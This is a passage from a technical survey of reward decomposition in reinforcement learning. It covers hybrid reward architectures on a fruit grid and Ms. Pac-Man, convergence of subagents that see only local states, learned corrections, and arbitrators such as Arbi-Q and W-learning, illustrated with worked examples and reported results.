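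He, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* that one round is also enough for a class of deterministic tasks. In these tasks, every action opens a new branch and the only reward is a fixed prize for success at the end. The random-policy value of an action is therefore above zero exactly when success is still possible after it. If success is possible at the start, an agent that always takes the highest-valued action keeps it possible at every step, and so succeeds. The bridge falls outside this class because it also has losses, which can outweigh a gain in the average.

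### Collecting fruit on a 10×10 grid

Van Seijen and colleagues first compared the architecture with a DQN on a task without ghosts. Ten squares of a 10×10 grid can hold fruit, and each episode places fruit on five of them. Each fruit is worth 1, and the episode ends when the agent has eaten all five or after 300 steps. The network had 110 yes-or-no inputs for the agent's position and the fruits, a hidden layer of 250 units, and ten heads, one for each possible fruit, with four outputs each. The training data came from random moves, and the researchers measured the greedy policy's performance after every episode.

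The hybrid agent clearly outperformed the DQN, although the two networks were identical. The researchers tuned the discount factor and learning rate separately for each method, so they could have lowered the independent target's discount factor to avoid attractors. The hybrid agent still performed best with the random-policy target.

The researchers also trained the DQN on random-policy values for the total reward, the same values that the hybrid agent's heads add up to. It did worse than with its usual target, so the simpler target didn't help a learner that saw only the total. The hybrid agent had the advantage of learning the values in parts, with a separate error signal for each fruit.

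The researchers then added knowledge of the task in three stages:

1. Each head received only the agent's position and whether its own fruit was present.
2. Each head also output zero once its fruit was gone, instead of having to learn this. The remaining inputs were then so simple that the researchers removed the hidden layer, which turned each head into an exact table.
3. Each head learned the value of reaching its square, whether or not a fruit was there. It used these values when a fruit was present and output zero otherwise, so it could learn from episodes in which its square was empty.

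The additions brought further large improvements, with a big jump at the second stage. A DQN with the first stage's restricted connections did worse than an ordinary DQN, so that stage doesn't help every learner. Each fruit's value depends on two facts, and a head that predicts only that value can ignore the rest. But the value of the whole task depends on where the fruits are relative to one another, so a network that has to predict it may do worse when the designer separates the inputs.

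### *Ms. Pac-Man*

The agent for *Ms. Pac-Man* takes the third stage much further. According to Microsoft, it has about 160 subagents per map, one for each object. For each position Ms. Pac-Man visits, the agent learns a table of how readily she would reach it by moving randomly, on a scale from 0 to 1 with a discount of 0.99. It learns these tables instead of separate values for each subagent. The game's four maps have close to 1,800 of these value functions in total, each covering up to about 950 combinations of position and direction.

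For each object, the agent takes the table for the object's current square and multiplies its values by a weight: 10 for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet, 200 for a fruit, 1,000 for a blue ghost and −1,000 for a normal ghost. If a move has a value of 0.3 for reaching a certain square, a pellet there adds 3 to the move's total and a normal ghost there subtracts 300. When a ghost moves, the agent uses the table for the ghost's new square, so it can react immediately without further learning. But each table treats its square as a fixed destination, so the agent doesn't account for where the ghost will go next.

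This first version played badly because it kept repeating the same poor route. To make each game start differently, the researchers added a head that output random values between 0 and 20 for the first 50 steps. The score then rose to about 10,000 points before starting to fall. The researchers wrote that the system became more "easily scared" as it learned. When only a few pellets remained, the ghosts' values outweighed the pellets' values, and the agent had difficulty finishing levels.

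Suppose, for example, that a step to the left raises the value for reaching the last pellet from 0.30 to 0.35, which adds 0.5 to the total. The same step raises the value for reaching a distant ghost's square from 0.010 to 0.011, which subtracts 1. The total falls, so the agent turns away from the pellet, although a competent player could eat it long before the ghost arrived. Random-policy values make the problem worse because they include the risk of blundering into a ghost that the real agent would avoid. Laroche and colleagues saw the same behaviour in their game, Pac-Boy.

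The researchers fixed this by changing the arbitrator. It now added up the values of everything that earns points, rescaled the sum to lie between 0 and 1, and weighted the ghosts by −10 instead of −1,000. The points then stayed on the same scale however few pellets were left, and the distant ghost in the example would subtract only 0.01. However, the arbitrator's totals were no longer the random policy's values for any fixed reward, so the target lost the advantage of exact addition. A second exploration head, which favoured moves the agent had seldom tried, made learning faster.

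The final agent played under two test conditions. Under the *fixed start*, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps before it takes control. The delay is supposed to vary the game, but *Ms. Pac-Man* opens with an inactive period longer than the delay, so every game starts the same way. Under the *random start*, the agent takes over at a random point in a game that a human has begun.

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
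|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier agent | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
| A3C with pixels | 2,168 | 626 |

For comparison, the researchers trained A3C, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, on 800 million frames. They trained the hybrid agent on about 150 million. The hybrid agent scored only 6% lower at the random start, so it wasn't depending on a familiar opening.

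### The 999,990-point game

Van Seijen and colleagues also reported a score of 999,990, the highest the game can display before its counter returns to zero. The human record at the time was 266,330. To get this score, they added a head that memorized actions. Whenever the agent completed a level without losing a life, this head stored the sequence of moves. When the same level came up again, it gave each stored move such a high value that the arbitrator had to choose it.

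Replaying moves works because the emulator's random number generator always starts from the same seed, so the same moves from the same start meet the same ghosts in the same places. The agent needed to complete each level only once, and it reached the maximum score in fewer than 3,000 games. Van Seijen and colleagues say that this head doesn't generalize and that the experiment exploits a weakness in the fixed-start test. A referee of their paper thought the same head could be added to any agent. The score of 999,990 points is therefore not evidence for splitting the reward.

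Many researchers now make the emulator unpredictable. In a typical setup, described in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the emulator ignores the agent's new action with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous one. Ten changes of direction would all take effect on time in only about 6% of attempts, so a memorized route would soon fail. But *AtariBench* (2026), which tests models that take both images and text, turns off these "sticky actions" to remove randomness.

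### How much the split contributed

The agent scored above 20,000 without the memory head, but it relied on a lot of hand-supplied knowledge. The researchers gave it the position of every object, a separate set of tables for each map, and weights for each kind of object. One referee complained that it was unclear whether the high scores came from splitting the reward or from such task-specific choices.

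The A3C comparison addresses part of this complaint. Giving A3C the object positions barely changed its scores, so the positions alone can't explain the hybrid agent's lead. Van Seijen and colleagues conclude that *Ms. Pac-Man* is hard because its value function is complicated, not because the screen is hard to read. But A3C had no tables for reaching individual squares and no special exploration heads. The experiment therefore compares a standard learner with one that combines the split with other knowledge. The split makes that knowledge usable, because without separate subagents there would be nowhere to put a table for one square.

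Zhang and colleagues tested a split reward on its own. They trained learners from pixels on six Atari games, including *Ms. Pac-Man*, where they separated the points for pellets from the points for ghosts. Their method predicts the joint distribution of the component returns and uses the joint-greedy next action. It matched or beat the independent hybrid architecture in all six games, but in several it did no better than a similar method that learned only from the total reward. Splitting the reward by kind of event does little to simplify the value functions, since the value of all the pellets together still depends on most of the screen. The result suggests that a split helps less when its parts are nearly as complicated as the whole.

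The cleanest evidence for splitting the reward comes from the fruit task, where the hybrid agent and the DQN had the same network and inputs. But the hybrid agent received extra information, because its rewards identified which fruit it had eaten.

### What later agents scored

The *Ms. Pac-Man* result is still a common reason for citing the architecture. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) mentions the above-human score when introducing its method for robots. But the score stood as a record for only about two years. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports 243,401 points for MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model of the game, and 42,282 for an earlier agent, R2D2. *Agent57* (2020) reports 63,994 for an agent designed to play all 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. None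 of these three agents needed a designer to split the reward or locate the ghosts.

These scores are closest to the hybrid agent's fixed-start result. MuZero started its games with a random delay, which has no effect in *Ms. Pac-Man*. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) reports that the original version also trained without sticky actions. A later version trained and tested with them had almost the same average score over all the games, so MuZero's general strength doesn't seem to depend on a predictable emulator. Later papers also use different human scores for comparison. The score for an ordinary player is 6,952 points, less than half of the earlier 15,693, and the record is 290,090, which MuZero didn't reach.

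Many of the higher scores also took far more experience than the hybrid agent's roughly 150 million frames. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) lists 100 billion frames for Agent57's result and one billion for its own agent's 31,403 points. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) gives scores at 200 million frames, which is closer to the hybrid agent's total. MuZero scored 51,310, the paper's own agent Dreamer 24,079 and PPO 7,041. Dreamer came within about 5% of the hybrid agent's fixed-start score while learning from the screen and using the same settings for many kinds of task.

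## Letting each subagent see only part of the state

Small local states are a main reason for splitting a reward. *Separation of Concerns in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that collects fruit on a 10×10 grid. With five fruits, the full problem has $10^{12}$ states, but five subagents that each see only the robot and one fruit need only 50,000 states in total. The optimality proofs for the joint-greedy update and local Sarsa don't cover these subagents, because the proofs require every subagent to observe everything the arbitrator's choice depends on, which here means all five fruits.

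### A goal that one subagent can't see

An invented example shows what can go wrong. The discount is 0.9, and the agent starts outside a room. It can either end the episode immediately with a reward of 0.7 for subagent 1 or enter the room. The room always contains goal 1, which gives subagent 1 a reward of 1. In half of all episodes it also contains goal 2, which gives subagent 2 a reward of 2. Taking either goal ends the episode. Subagent 2 observes from the start whether goal 2 is there, but subagent 1 observes only whether the agent is outside or inside.

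The arbitrator takes goal 2 when the room holds both goals, so subagent 1 gets no reward, and takes goal 1 when it is the only goal there. Under the joint-greedy update, half of subagent 1's updates for entering the room therefore move towards 0.9 and the other half towards 0. Subagent 1 can't distinguish the two cases, so it has a single value for both, which settles around the average of 0.45.

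| | Room holds both goals | Room holds only goal 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1's value for entering | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Subagent 2's value for entering | 1.80 | 0 |
| Sum for entering | 2.25 | 0.45 |
| True optimal value of entering | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| Value of taking the 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The arbitrator correctly enters the room when it contains both goals. When the room contains only goal 1, the arbitrator takes the 0.7, even though entering is worth 0.9.

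Independent Q-learning can only make the summed values too high, but here the sum is 0.45 too high in one case and 0.45 too low in the other. The errors average to zero, which doesn't help an arbitrator that has to choose in each case separately. If subagent 1 could also see whether goal 2 was there, it would learn 0 for one case and 0.9 for the other, and both sums would be exact.

### Learning from the agent's own choices

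The value of 0.45 assumes that the agent enters equally often with and without goal 2, as it would if it moved at random during training. Suppose instead that the agent follows its arbitrator, except on a tenth of its steps, when it picks one of its two actions at random. It then enters 95% of the time when goal 2 is there, but only 5% when it isn't. Only one entry in twenty leads to goal 1, so subagent 1's value for entering falls from 0.45 to 0.045. If exploration fades out, the value goes to 0.

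This wouldn't happen with full observation, because each case would have its own entry in the table, and the number of visits would affect only how quickly that entry became accurate.

The agent's choices can also keep a bad estimate in place. Suppose the immediate reward is 0.4 instead of 0.7. If subagent 1's value for entering starts at 0.45, the agent enters in both cases, so the data stay balanced, the value remains at 0.45 and the agent behaves optimally. If the value starts well below 0.4, the agent rarely enters without goal 2, and the value stays near 0.045. Two copies of the same agent can therefore learn different policies in the same environment because their starting values differ, and further training won't remove the difference.

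### What a Markov local state guarantees

Some learning rules still converge when subagents have local states. The condition is that each local state is Markov. If $x_{i,t}$ is what subagent $i$ observes at step $t$, this means

$$P(x_{i,t+1} \mid x_{i,t}, a_t) = P(x_{i,t+1} \mid x_{i,t}, a_t, \ldots, x_{i,0}, a_0)$$

This condition means that once the subagent knows its current local state and the agent's action, its earlier observations don't help to predict what it will observe next. AvoidWolf meets the condition if the wolf wanders at random, but not if the wolf tends to keep walking in the same direction, because the wolf's previous square then helps to predict its next one. Adding the wolf's direction to the local state would restore the condition.

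Van Seijen and colleagues state in their 2016 paper that subagents learning off-policy converge if every local state is Markov and the arbitrator's rule for combining values stays fixed. What they converge to depends on the design, not on the learning algorithm. Laroche and colleagues spell out the short proof. Each subagent faces its own small Markov decision process, in which something else chooses the actions. An off-policy method such as Q-learning converges regardless of what chooses them, as long as every action keeps occurring in every local state.

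Laroche and colleagues apply the theorem to independent Q-learning and to the random-policy update. It doesn't promise an optimal agent under either rule. In the example with the room, subagent 1's local state is Markov, and the two rules give these sums for entering:

| Rule | Room holds both goals | Room holds only goal 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 2.70 | 0.90 |
| Random-policy update | 1.35 | 0.45 |
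| True optimal value | 1.80 | 0.90 |

Independent subagents make the right choice in both cases, because subagent 1 computes its values as if it will get goal 1, which it does whenever the choice is close. With random-policy values, the agent wrongly takes the 0.7 when goal 2 is absent.

Hiding goal 2 from subagent 1 doesn't change any number in this table, so the errors come from the two rules themselves. Neither rule depends on what the arbitrator will do, so subagent 1 would learn the same values if it saw the whole room.

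In their paper on the hybrid reward architecture, van Seijen and colleagues advise removing features that don't affect a subagent's reward, either directly or indirectly. The learning rule helps determine which features those are, as the example shows. Goal 2 is irrelevant to subagent 1 under independent Q-learning and the random-policy update, but it is relevant under the joint-greedy update because goal 2 changes the arbitrator's choice and therefore the reward subagent 1 can expect.

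### Why the joint-greedy update and local Sarsa lose their guarantees

A Markov local state lets a subagent predict its next observation *given* the agent's action. To use the joint-greedy update or local Sarsa accurately, it must also be able to predict which action the arbitrator will choose, and that depends on the full state. Laroche and colleagues express the difficulty by replacing the arbitrator's choice in the next state with subagent $i$'s local estimate of it, $\hat f_i(x')$. The summed values then satisfy

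$$Q_\Sigma(x,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r + \gamma \sum_i Q_i\big(x_i', \hat f_i(x')\big)\Big]$$

When every subagent sees the full state, each $\hat f_i$ is the same joint-greedy action, as the optimality proof requires. Subagents that see only local states may expect different actions. For example, when the agent enters a room with both goals, subagent 1 expects an even chance of reaching goal 1 and values that chance at 0.5, while subagent 2 expects the agent to reach goal 2, which it values at 2. Their values add up to 2.5, more than any action in the room can yield.

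Local Sarsa has the same problem. At an exploration rate of 0.1, subagent 1's value for entering is about 0.086, slightly higher than under the joint-greedy update because the agent sometimes takes goal 1 by accident. Sarsa requires exploration to fade, which would make the problem worse here by driving that value to 0.

The values may also fail to settle. Suppose that in half of all episodes a trap guards goal 1, and taking the goal would give subagent 2 a penalty of 2. In the other half there is no trap, and subagent 2 receives a reward of 1 as soon as the agent enters the room. Subagent 2 can see whether there is a trap, but subagent 1 can't. The immediate reward is again 0.7, and the agent can leave the room without collecting anything.

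As long as the agent enters only safe rooms, it always takes goal 1, and subagent 1's value for entering rises towards 0.9. When this value passes 0.7, the arbitrator starts to enter trapped rooms too. It leaves these without taking goal 1, because the subagents' values for taking it there add up to 1 − 2 = −1. Subagent 1 now gets no reward from half of all entries, so its value for entering falls towards 0.45. Once the value drops below 0.7, the arbitrator avoids trapped rooms and the value rises again. With a constant learning rate, this cycle never ends.

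Van Seijen and colleagues (2016) describe a related difficulty that arises when each learner controls some of the actions. If two learners depend on each other, each one's learning changes the other's environment, and they are not guaranteed to converge when they learn at the same time.

### When local values add up exactly

Chen and Peng (2025) treat the problem more generally in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*. They study agents that each have their own state, action and reward, and that learn from local observations while the team follows a fixed policy. In tabular learning, each agent's values converge to the solution of a "marginalized" Bellman equation, which averages over everything the agent can't see and weights each hidden situation by how often it occurs with the agent's own state and action under that policy. In the room example, the weights are 50% and 50% for balanced data,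 and 95% and 5% for an agent that explores on a tenth of its steps.

Chen and Peng also prove when the local values add up to the true joint value. They call a team *separable* if its transition probabilities are a weighted sum of transition probabilities for agents that move independently, with weights that add up to 1. The local values add up exactly if the team is separable, and they can do so for every possible reward only if it is. This requirement applies to any method that fits each agent's values from its own observations and rewards, including deep networks, so a larger network can't make up for missing information.

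Separable agents can still affect one another. In one of the paper's examples, a ride-hailing platform assigns each order to one of two drivers at random. The drivers are never both assigned, but their local values add up exactly because they move independently once the coin toss is settled. An agent with one body that moves at random is similar. Every subagent experiences the same random move, and given that move, none of them needs the others' observations to predict its own next state. This also explains why random-policy values add up even when the subagents have local states. This no longer holds when an arbitrator chooses actions by comparing sums, because what one subagent sees then affects which action the others experience.

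For teams that aren't separable, they bound the error at every state and action:

$$\big|\,Q^\pi - (Q_A + Q_B)\,\big| \;\le\; \frac{4\gamma\,E\,(r_A^{\max} + r_B^{\max})}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the two agents' local values, $r_A^{\max}$ and $r_B^{\max}$ are the largest sizes of their rewards, and $E$ measures how far the team's transitions are from the nearest separable ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is loose. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, it equals $720E$, while the true joint value can't exceed 20. So the bound is informative only if $E$ is at most a few hundredths.

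*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) bounds the error for networked agents by the sum of three terms, which come from each agent's limited view, approximation of the values, and limited training. The first term shrinks geometrically as the agents' views widen. More training reduces only the last term, so an engineer whose subagents have stopped improving may need to let them see more of the state.

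Both papers analyze the values of a given policy. Under the joint-greedy update, the policy changes along with the values, so these bounds don't rule out cycles like the one with the trap.

### Pac-Boy

An agent may still do well without guarantees. Laroche and colleagues tested several learning rules with local states in Pac-Boy, their fruit-collecting game in an 11×11 maze. At the start of each game, each of the 75 possible positions has a 50% chance of holding a fruit. Eating a fruit gives a reward of 1, and touching either of the two randomly moving ghosts gives a reward of −10. The game ends when the player has eaten every fruit or after 300 steps.

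Each fruit has a subagent, and so does each ghost. A fruit's subagent switches off when its fruit is gone, so its table needs only the player's 76 positions. A ghost's subagent sees the positions of the player and its own ghost, which gives 5,776 states, and the two ghosts' subagents share a table. Together, the tables cover 11,476 states. If every fruit's subagent also saw both ghosts, each would have 438,976 states instead of 76 and still wouldn't see the other fruits.

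All subagents learned at a constant rate of 0.1, and the agent usually took the action with the highest summed value. Training lasted 50 epochs of 20,000 steps, with 80 test games after each epoch. The two baselines had no subagents. One was linear Q-learning, which received the same information as all the subagents together. The other was a DQN, which received clipped rewards and images of the maze.

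| Learner | Discount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint-greedy subagents | 0.9 | Near-optimal |
| Independent subagents | 0.4 | Near-optimal |
| Random-policy subagents | 0.9 | Rarely ate all the fruit |
| DQN | | Far from optimal, sometimes hit by ghosts |
| Independent subagents | 0.9 | Barely better than linear Q-learning |

The joint-greedy agent reached a near-optimal policy within ten epochs. The independent agent with a discount of 0.4 trained slightly faster and tended to finish a game about 20 steps sooner. With a discount of 0.9, independent subagents clearly showed the attractor problem. The player went straight to the centre of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close, then avoided it perfectly. The random-policy agent avoided distant ghosts so strongly that it could not reliably finish the last fruits.

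The joint-greedy agent probably did well because the order of goals matters less in Pac-Boy than in the room example. In the room, taking goal 2 ends the episode, so goal 1 can no longer be reached. In Pac-Boy, a fruit that the arbitrator passes over is still there later, so a fruit's subagent that can't predict the arbitrator's route is usually wrong about when it will get its reward but seldom about whether it will. A game with goals that exclude one another would be a harder test. The experiment didn't include local Sarsa, and it can't show how much performance is lost by using local states, because no one can train a table for the whole game's $10^{28}$ states for comparison.

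The researchers then added random noise to every subagent's reward at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1. The joint-greedy agent did better than the independent agent even when its noise had 100 times the variance. Noise easily hides distant rewards when the discount is low. At a discount of 0.4, a fruit that the player would reach on its sixth step is worth only 0.010, about the standard deviation of the smaller noise. The arbitrator also adds up the noise of nearly 40 subagents, and a constant learning rate never averages it away completely. The joint-greedy update therefore looks like the safer choice when rewards are noisy or far away, even though both agents are near-optimal in the table.

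### Adding a learned correction

Another approach is to keep the local values and learn what they get wrong. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* first trains each subagent separately on its own small problem. It then freezes their values and trains a network $\delta$ that sees the full state:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i Q_i(s_i,a) + \delta(s,a)$$

The correction learns by Q-learning on the total reward. Its target is what the combined values leave out:

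$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \sum_i Q_i(s_i,a)$$

In the room example, the independent subagents' values add up to the correct total for every action except entering a room with both goals, where they add up to 2.70 instead of 1.80. The learned correction has to be −0.90 in that case and 0 everywhere else.

If $\delta$ were stored in a table, this would be ordinary Q-learning with the sums of the subagents' values as starting values. It would converge to the optimum under the usual conditions, but it would need an entry for every full state, which the designer wanted to avoid. The method therefore uses a network for $\delta$, in the hope that the correction is simpler than the values. The paper gives no guarantee of convergence and warns that the correction may get stuck in a local optimum, or make the agent worse during training because the network starts from random weights.

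In the main test, a simulated car approaches a crosswalk while an obstacle hides part of the road. The car can brake hard, brake moderately, keep its speed or accelerate. Its reward is 1 for getting past the crosswalk, -1 for a collision and 0 if it takes longer than 20 seconds. Up to ten pedestrians may be present. Each local value function depends only on the car and one pedestrian, and is calculated as if no one else were there.

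Every method had a budget of one million training samples. The corrected agents spent half of it on the one-pedestrian problem and half on the correction. The researchers trained many versions of each agent with different settings, and compared the fastest versions that had no collisions in 1,000 simulations:

| Method | Average time to cross |
|---|---|
| DQN on the full problem | 10.70 s |
| Sum of local values | 10.06 s |
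| Sum with correction | 9.84 s |
| Minimum of local values | 9.65 s |
| Minimum with correction | 8.38 s |

The correction made the agent 0.22 seconds faster when it added the local values, and 1.27 seconds faster when it used only the value for the most endangered pedestrian. A perfect correction would have made the two agents equally fast, because both would have had the true optimal values. The agent that used the sum was still at least 1.46 seconds slower than it could have been, so the correction fixed only a small part of its error. One reason may be that each local problem includes the reward for crossing, so the sum can count this reward up to ten times. The safety result is also uncertain, because an agent with no collisions in 1,000 simulations could still have a true collision rate of about 0.3%.

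A second test, based on a problem from Russell and Zimdars, involves ten fishing boats. A central arbitrator decides what share of the fish each boat may catch in its own region, and the remaining fish from all regions breed together. Each local value function takes only the fish in one region as input, so it can't account for whether the total stock is about to collapse. Adding the local values gave an average score of 12.62, hardly better than the 12.47 for a fixed rule of catching 30% everywhere. Corrections based on all ten regions raised the score to 13.9, while networks given all the regions from the start scored 13.7. The corrected agent used 100,000 samples for the local values and 60,000 for the corrections, the same total as the other networks. In this problem, giving the learner the full state mattered much more than whether it started from local values.

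### Hiding actions instead of state

A designer can also simplify the subagents' task without hiding any of the state. *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) trains a two-armed mobile robot on tasks such as wiping a whiteboard and sweeping rubbish into a bag. Each part of the reward has its own value function, which receives the robot's full observation but only some parts of its action. The robot learned these action parts in a simulator, where training encouraged each one to control a single thing, such as the position of the robot's base. The value functions all evaluate the same policy and receive every observation it uses, so the hidden-goal problem doesn't arise.

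The robot learns from data which parts of the action matter for each reward. A model predicts each reward from the robot's observation and action, first with the whole action and then with one part removed. If removing the part makes the prediction clearly worse, the value function for that reward keeps that part as an input.

After 50 minutes of real-world practice, the robot succeeded in 9, 8, 9 and 7 out of 10 attempts at four tasks. None of the three competing methods succeeded more than 4 times out of 10 on any task. The comparison covers the whole system, including the practice in simulation, so it doesn't show how much the selective value functions contributed.

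Their selection test also has a weakness, because it measures only the reward the robot earns while it carries out one of these learned actions, which may last several steps. A part of the action that makes no difference to a reward during that time can still affect it later, for example by moving the base to a place from which the arm can't reach the board. A value function that ignores this part would miss that later effect.

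## Combining the values: scales, weights and other arbitrators

An arbitrator that adds perfectly accurate values can still choose badly if the subagents measure reward in different units. Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, gives a small example. The bunny, the wolf and the food stand in a row, in that order. The bunny can step right, into the wolf, or left, away from both. AvoidWolf's reward for a safe step is 0.5 here, and the values look only a step or two ahead:

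| Move | FindFood | AvoidWolf | Sum | FindFood × 10 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 8.00 | 7.60 |
| Left | 0.62 | 0.95 | 1.57 | 6.20 | 7.15 |

(Simpkins prints 0.72 where the table has 0.62, but the formula gives 0.62 and the bunny's choice is the same.)

With the original rewards, the bunny backs away. If a programmer multiplies FindFood's rewards by ten, the bunny walks into the wolf. FindFood still ranks the two moves in the same order, but the gap between their values has grown from 0.18 to 1.8, which exceeds AvoidWolf's gap of 1.35. The choice changes at a factor of 7.5, so tripling the rewards would not change the bunny's move in this state. Other states are more sensitive. In the table from the first section, the bunny goes south instead of east once AvoidWolf's values are multiplied by more than 2.5.

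The subagents' rewards must be in the same unit, but they don't need the same zero point. In a game that never ends, adding a constant $c$ to all of FindFood's rewards adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to all its values, so it can't change which action the arbitrator chooses. But if episodes can end, the constant also rewards or penalizes the agent for making them longer.

### Deliberate weights and accidental scale

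A designer may want one goal to count for more than another. The arbitrator can then use a weighted sum:

$$a = \arg\max_a \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s,a)$$

Giving a subagent a weight of ten has the same effect as multiplying its rewards by ten. For this reason, Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, does not rescale the rewards. A subagent that gets −10 for seeing a predator should win more often than one that gets −0.1, and rescaling both to the same range would erase a difference the designer intended. The sum is the same whether the designer chose a scale deliberately or by accident. A designer can show which scaling is deliberate by writing every reward in natural units, such as meals or captures, and keeping all the weights in one place.

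Automatic rescaling has another drawback if the arbitrator does it separately in each state. When the wolf is far away, AvoidWolf's values might be 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.90. Stretching them to run from 0 to 1 would give this trivial preference as much influence as the need to escape a wolf on the next square. Van Seijen and colleagues rescaled the summed point values in *Ms. Pac-Man*, but their aim was to keep the last few pellets attractive.

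Measuring the strength of each subagent's preference doesn't remove the dependence on reward scale either. Simpkins describes two arbitrators by Zhang, Song and Ballard that weight each subagent by the standard deviation of its values in the current state. One obeys the subagent with the largest weight, and the other holds a weighted vote. In the first section's table, the standard deviations are 0.29 for FindFood and 0.50 for AvoidWolf, so both arbitrators send the bunny south. Multiplying FindFood's rewards by ten raises its standard deviation to 2.9, and both arbitrators then send the bunny north.

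### The bunny-and-wolf experiment

Simpkins and Isbell tested the effect of scale over whole training runs. They trained one GM-Sarsa agent with the usual rewards and another with AvoidWolf's rewards multiplied by ten, as if a programmer had swapped in a module from a different project. The exploration rate fell linearly from 0.4. They paused learning a hundred times during training to measure the greedy policy's average score per step. A step scored 1 for a meal, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 otherwise.

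The agent with the scaled rewards settled at a lower score. Learning curves show the decline, but the paper gives no number for its size.

The score fell because the new rewards no longer weight meals and captures equally, as the score does. Compared with an uneventful step, a meal adds 1.1 to the original total reward and a capture subtracts 1.1. The score adds 0.5 for a meal and subtracts 0.5 for a capture, so apart from discounting, the original agent was already maximizing the score. After the change, a meal still adds 1.1 but a capture subtracts 11, so the agent will give up as many as ten meals to avoid one capture. An arbitrator with a weight of 0.1 on AvoidWolf would have restored the original balance.

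### Learning which subagent to obey

Simpkins and Isbell wanted to let programmers combine modules without looking for such factors. In their method, *Arbi-Q*, the arbitrator is also a reinforcement learner, and its actions are choices of subagent. At each step it picks a subagent, and the agent takes the action that this subagent values most, apart from some exploration. The arbitrator then uses its own reward to update its value for picking that subagent. All the subagents use their separate rewards to update their values for the action taken.

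In the example with the wolf between the bunny and the food, Simpkins gives the arbitrator's value for picking FindFood as 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5, since the wolf eats the bunny. The value for picking AvoidWolf is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, so the arbitrator picks AvoidWolf and the bunny goes left. Multiplying FindFood's rewards by ten changes neither number, because the arbitrator never uses FindFood's values and FindFood's highest-valued action stays the same.

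In the experiment, Arbi-Q scored about as well as GM-Sarsa did with matched rewards, and its scores did not fall when the researchers scaled AvoidWolf's rewards. It did equally well with Q-learning in place of Sarsa.

But someone still has to set the value of a meal relative to a capture, now in the arbitrator's reward. Simpkins and Isbell did this by using the test score as that reward. This also made the comparison uneven, because Arbi-Q trained on the measure of success itself, while GM-Sarsa had only the mismatched rewards.

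Arbi-Q can also need a lot of memory. If the arbitrator observes the full state, its table has 15,625 × 2 = 31,250 entries, on top of the subagents' 5,000, compared with 62,500 for a single learner. The saving depends on having fewer subagents than actions, so it would disappear with four subagents. Simpkins and Isbell suggest giving the arbitrator a reduced state, but whether this works depends on the arbitrator's reward.

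They also say that Arbi-Q inherits Sarsa's convergence guarantee. They mention the option of letting the subagents finish learning first, and the guarantee is clearest in that case. While a subagent is still learning, picking it can lead to a different move each time, so the arbitrator's problem keeps changing.

Arbi-Q learns to maximise the arbitrator's reward rather than the sum of the component rewards. Even if a designer makes the two equal, Arbi-Q can at best learn when to switch between the subagents' top-ranked actions, so it can't choose a compromise action.

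### An impossibility argument

Simpkins and Isbell present Arbi-Q as a way around an impossibility result by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006). The result applies Arrow's theorem, which is about elections, by treating subagents as voters and actions as candidates. With three or more actions, no arbitrator that works only from the subagents' preferences can meet all five of these conditions:

- *Universality*: it can handle any possible set of subagents.
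- *Unanimity*: if every subagent prefers action A, it selects A.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: whether some other action C is available makes no difference to how A compares with B.
- *Scale invariance*: multiplying one subagent's values by a positive number doesn't change the selected action.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no subagent gets its way all the time.

Addition meets four of the five conditions. An arbitrator can add any set of values. If every subagent values A more highly than B, A has the higher sum. The sums for A and B don't depend on the values for C. And no subagent is a dictator, because the others can outweigh it if their values differ enough. Addition fails only scale invariance, as the tenfold change shows. Since the theorem requires every arbitrator to give up at least one condition, it doesn't rule out adding values.

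Multiplying the values doesn't keep all five. It fails universality because values can be negative, like AvoidWolf's −0.6 for going north, and two negative values have a positive product. If every value is positive, a tenfold change in one subagent's values multiplies every action's product by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged, but even then the rule wouldn't maximize the summed reward.

Arbi-Q gives up non-dictatorship if the arbitrator counts as a special subagent whose preference always decides the outcome. It also uses information the theorem doesn't allow for, a reward that determines how to trade off the goals.

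### When a common unit is justified

Whether the loss of scale invariance matters depends on where the rewards come from. If a designer splits one existing reward, the parts already share a unit. In Lunar Lander, for example, the ratio between the crash and fuel penalties is part of the game. An arbitrator that behaved the same way whether the crash penalty was 100 points or 1 could not be optimal in both versions of the game. Scale invariance would therefore be a defect for a designer who wants to maximize a given total reward.

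If different programmers wrote the subagents, their rewards don't determine how many meals should offset a capture. The designer has to decide, and can do so by finding outcomes that seem equally good. Suppose five extra meals would just make up for one extra capture. Compared with an uneventful step, five meals add 5.5 to FindFood's reward and a capture subtracts 1.1 from AvoidWolf's. Ignoring discounting, AvoidWolf therefore needs a weight of 5.

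A designer who can't answer that question may prefer a different arbitrator. But most alternatives still compare the subagents' rewards in some way, and few are designed to maximize the total.

### Competing by what each subagent stands to lose

In *W-learning*, which sends the bunny south in the first section's example, the subagent with the highest weight controls the agent. Each subagent learns its Q-values by Q-learning and also learns a weight $W_i(s)$ for each state. After each step, every subagent that wasn't in control updates its weight towards what it lost:

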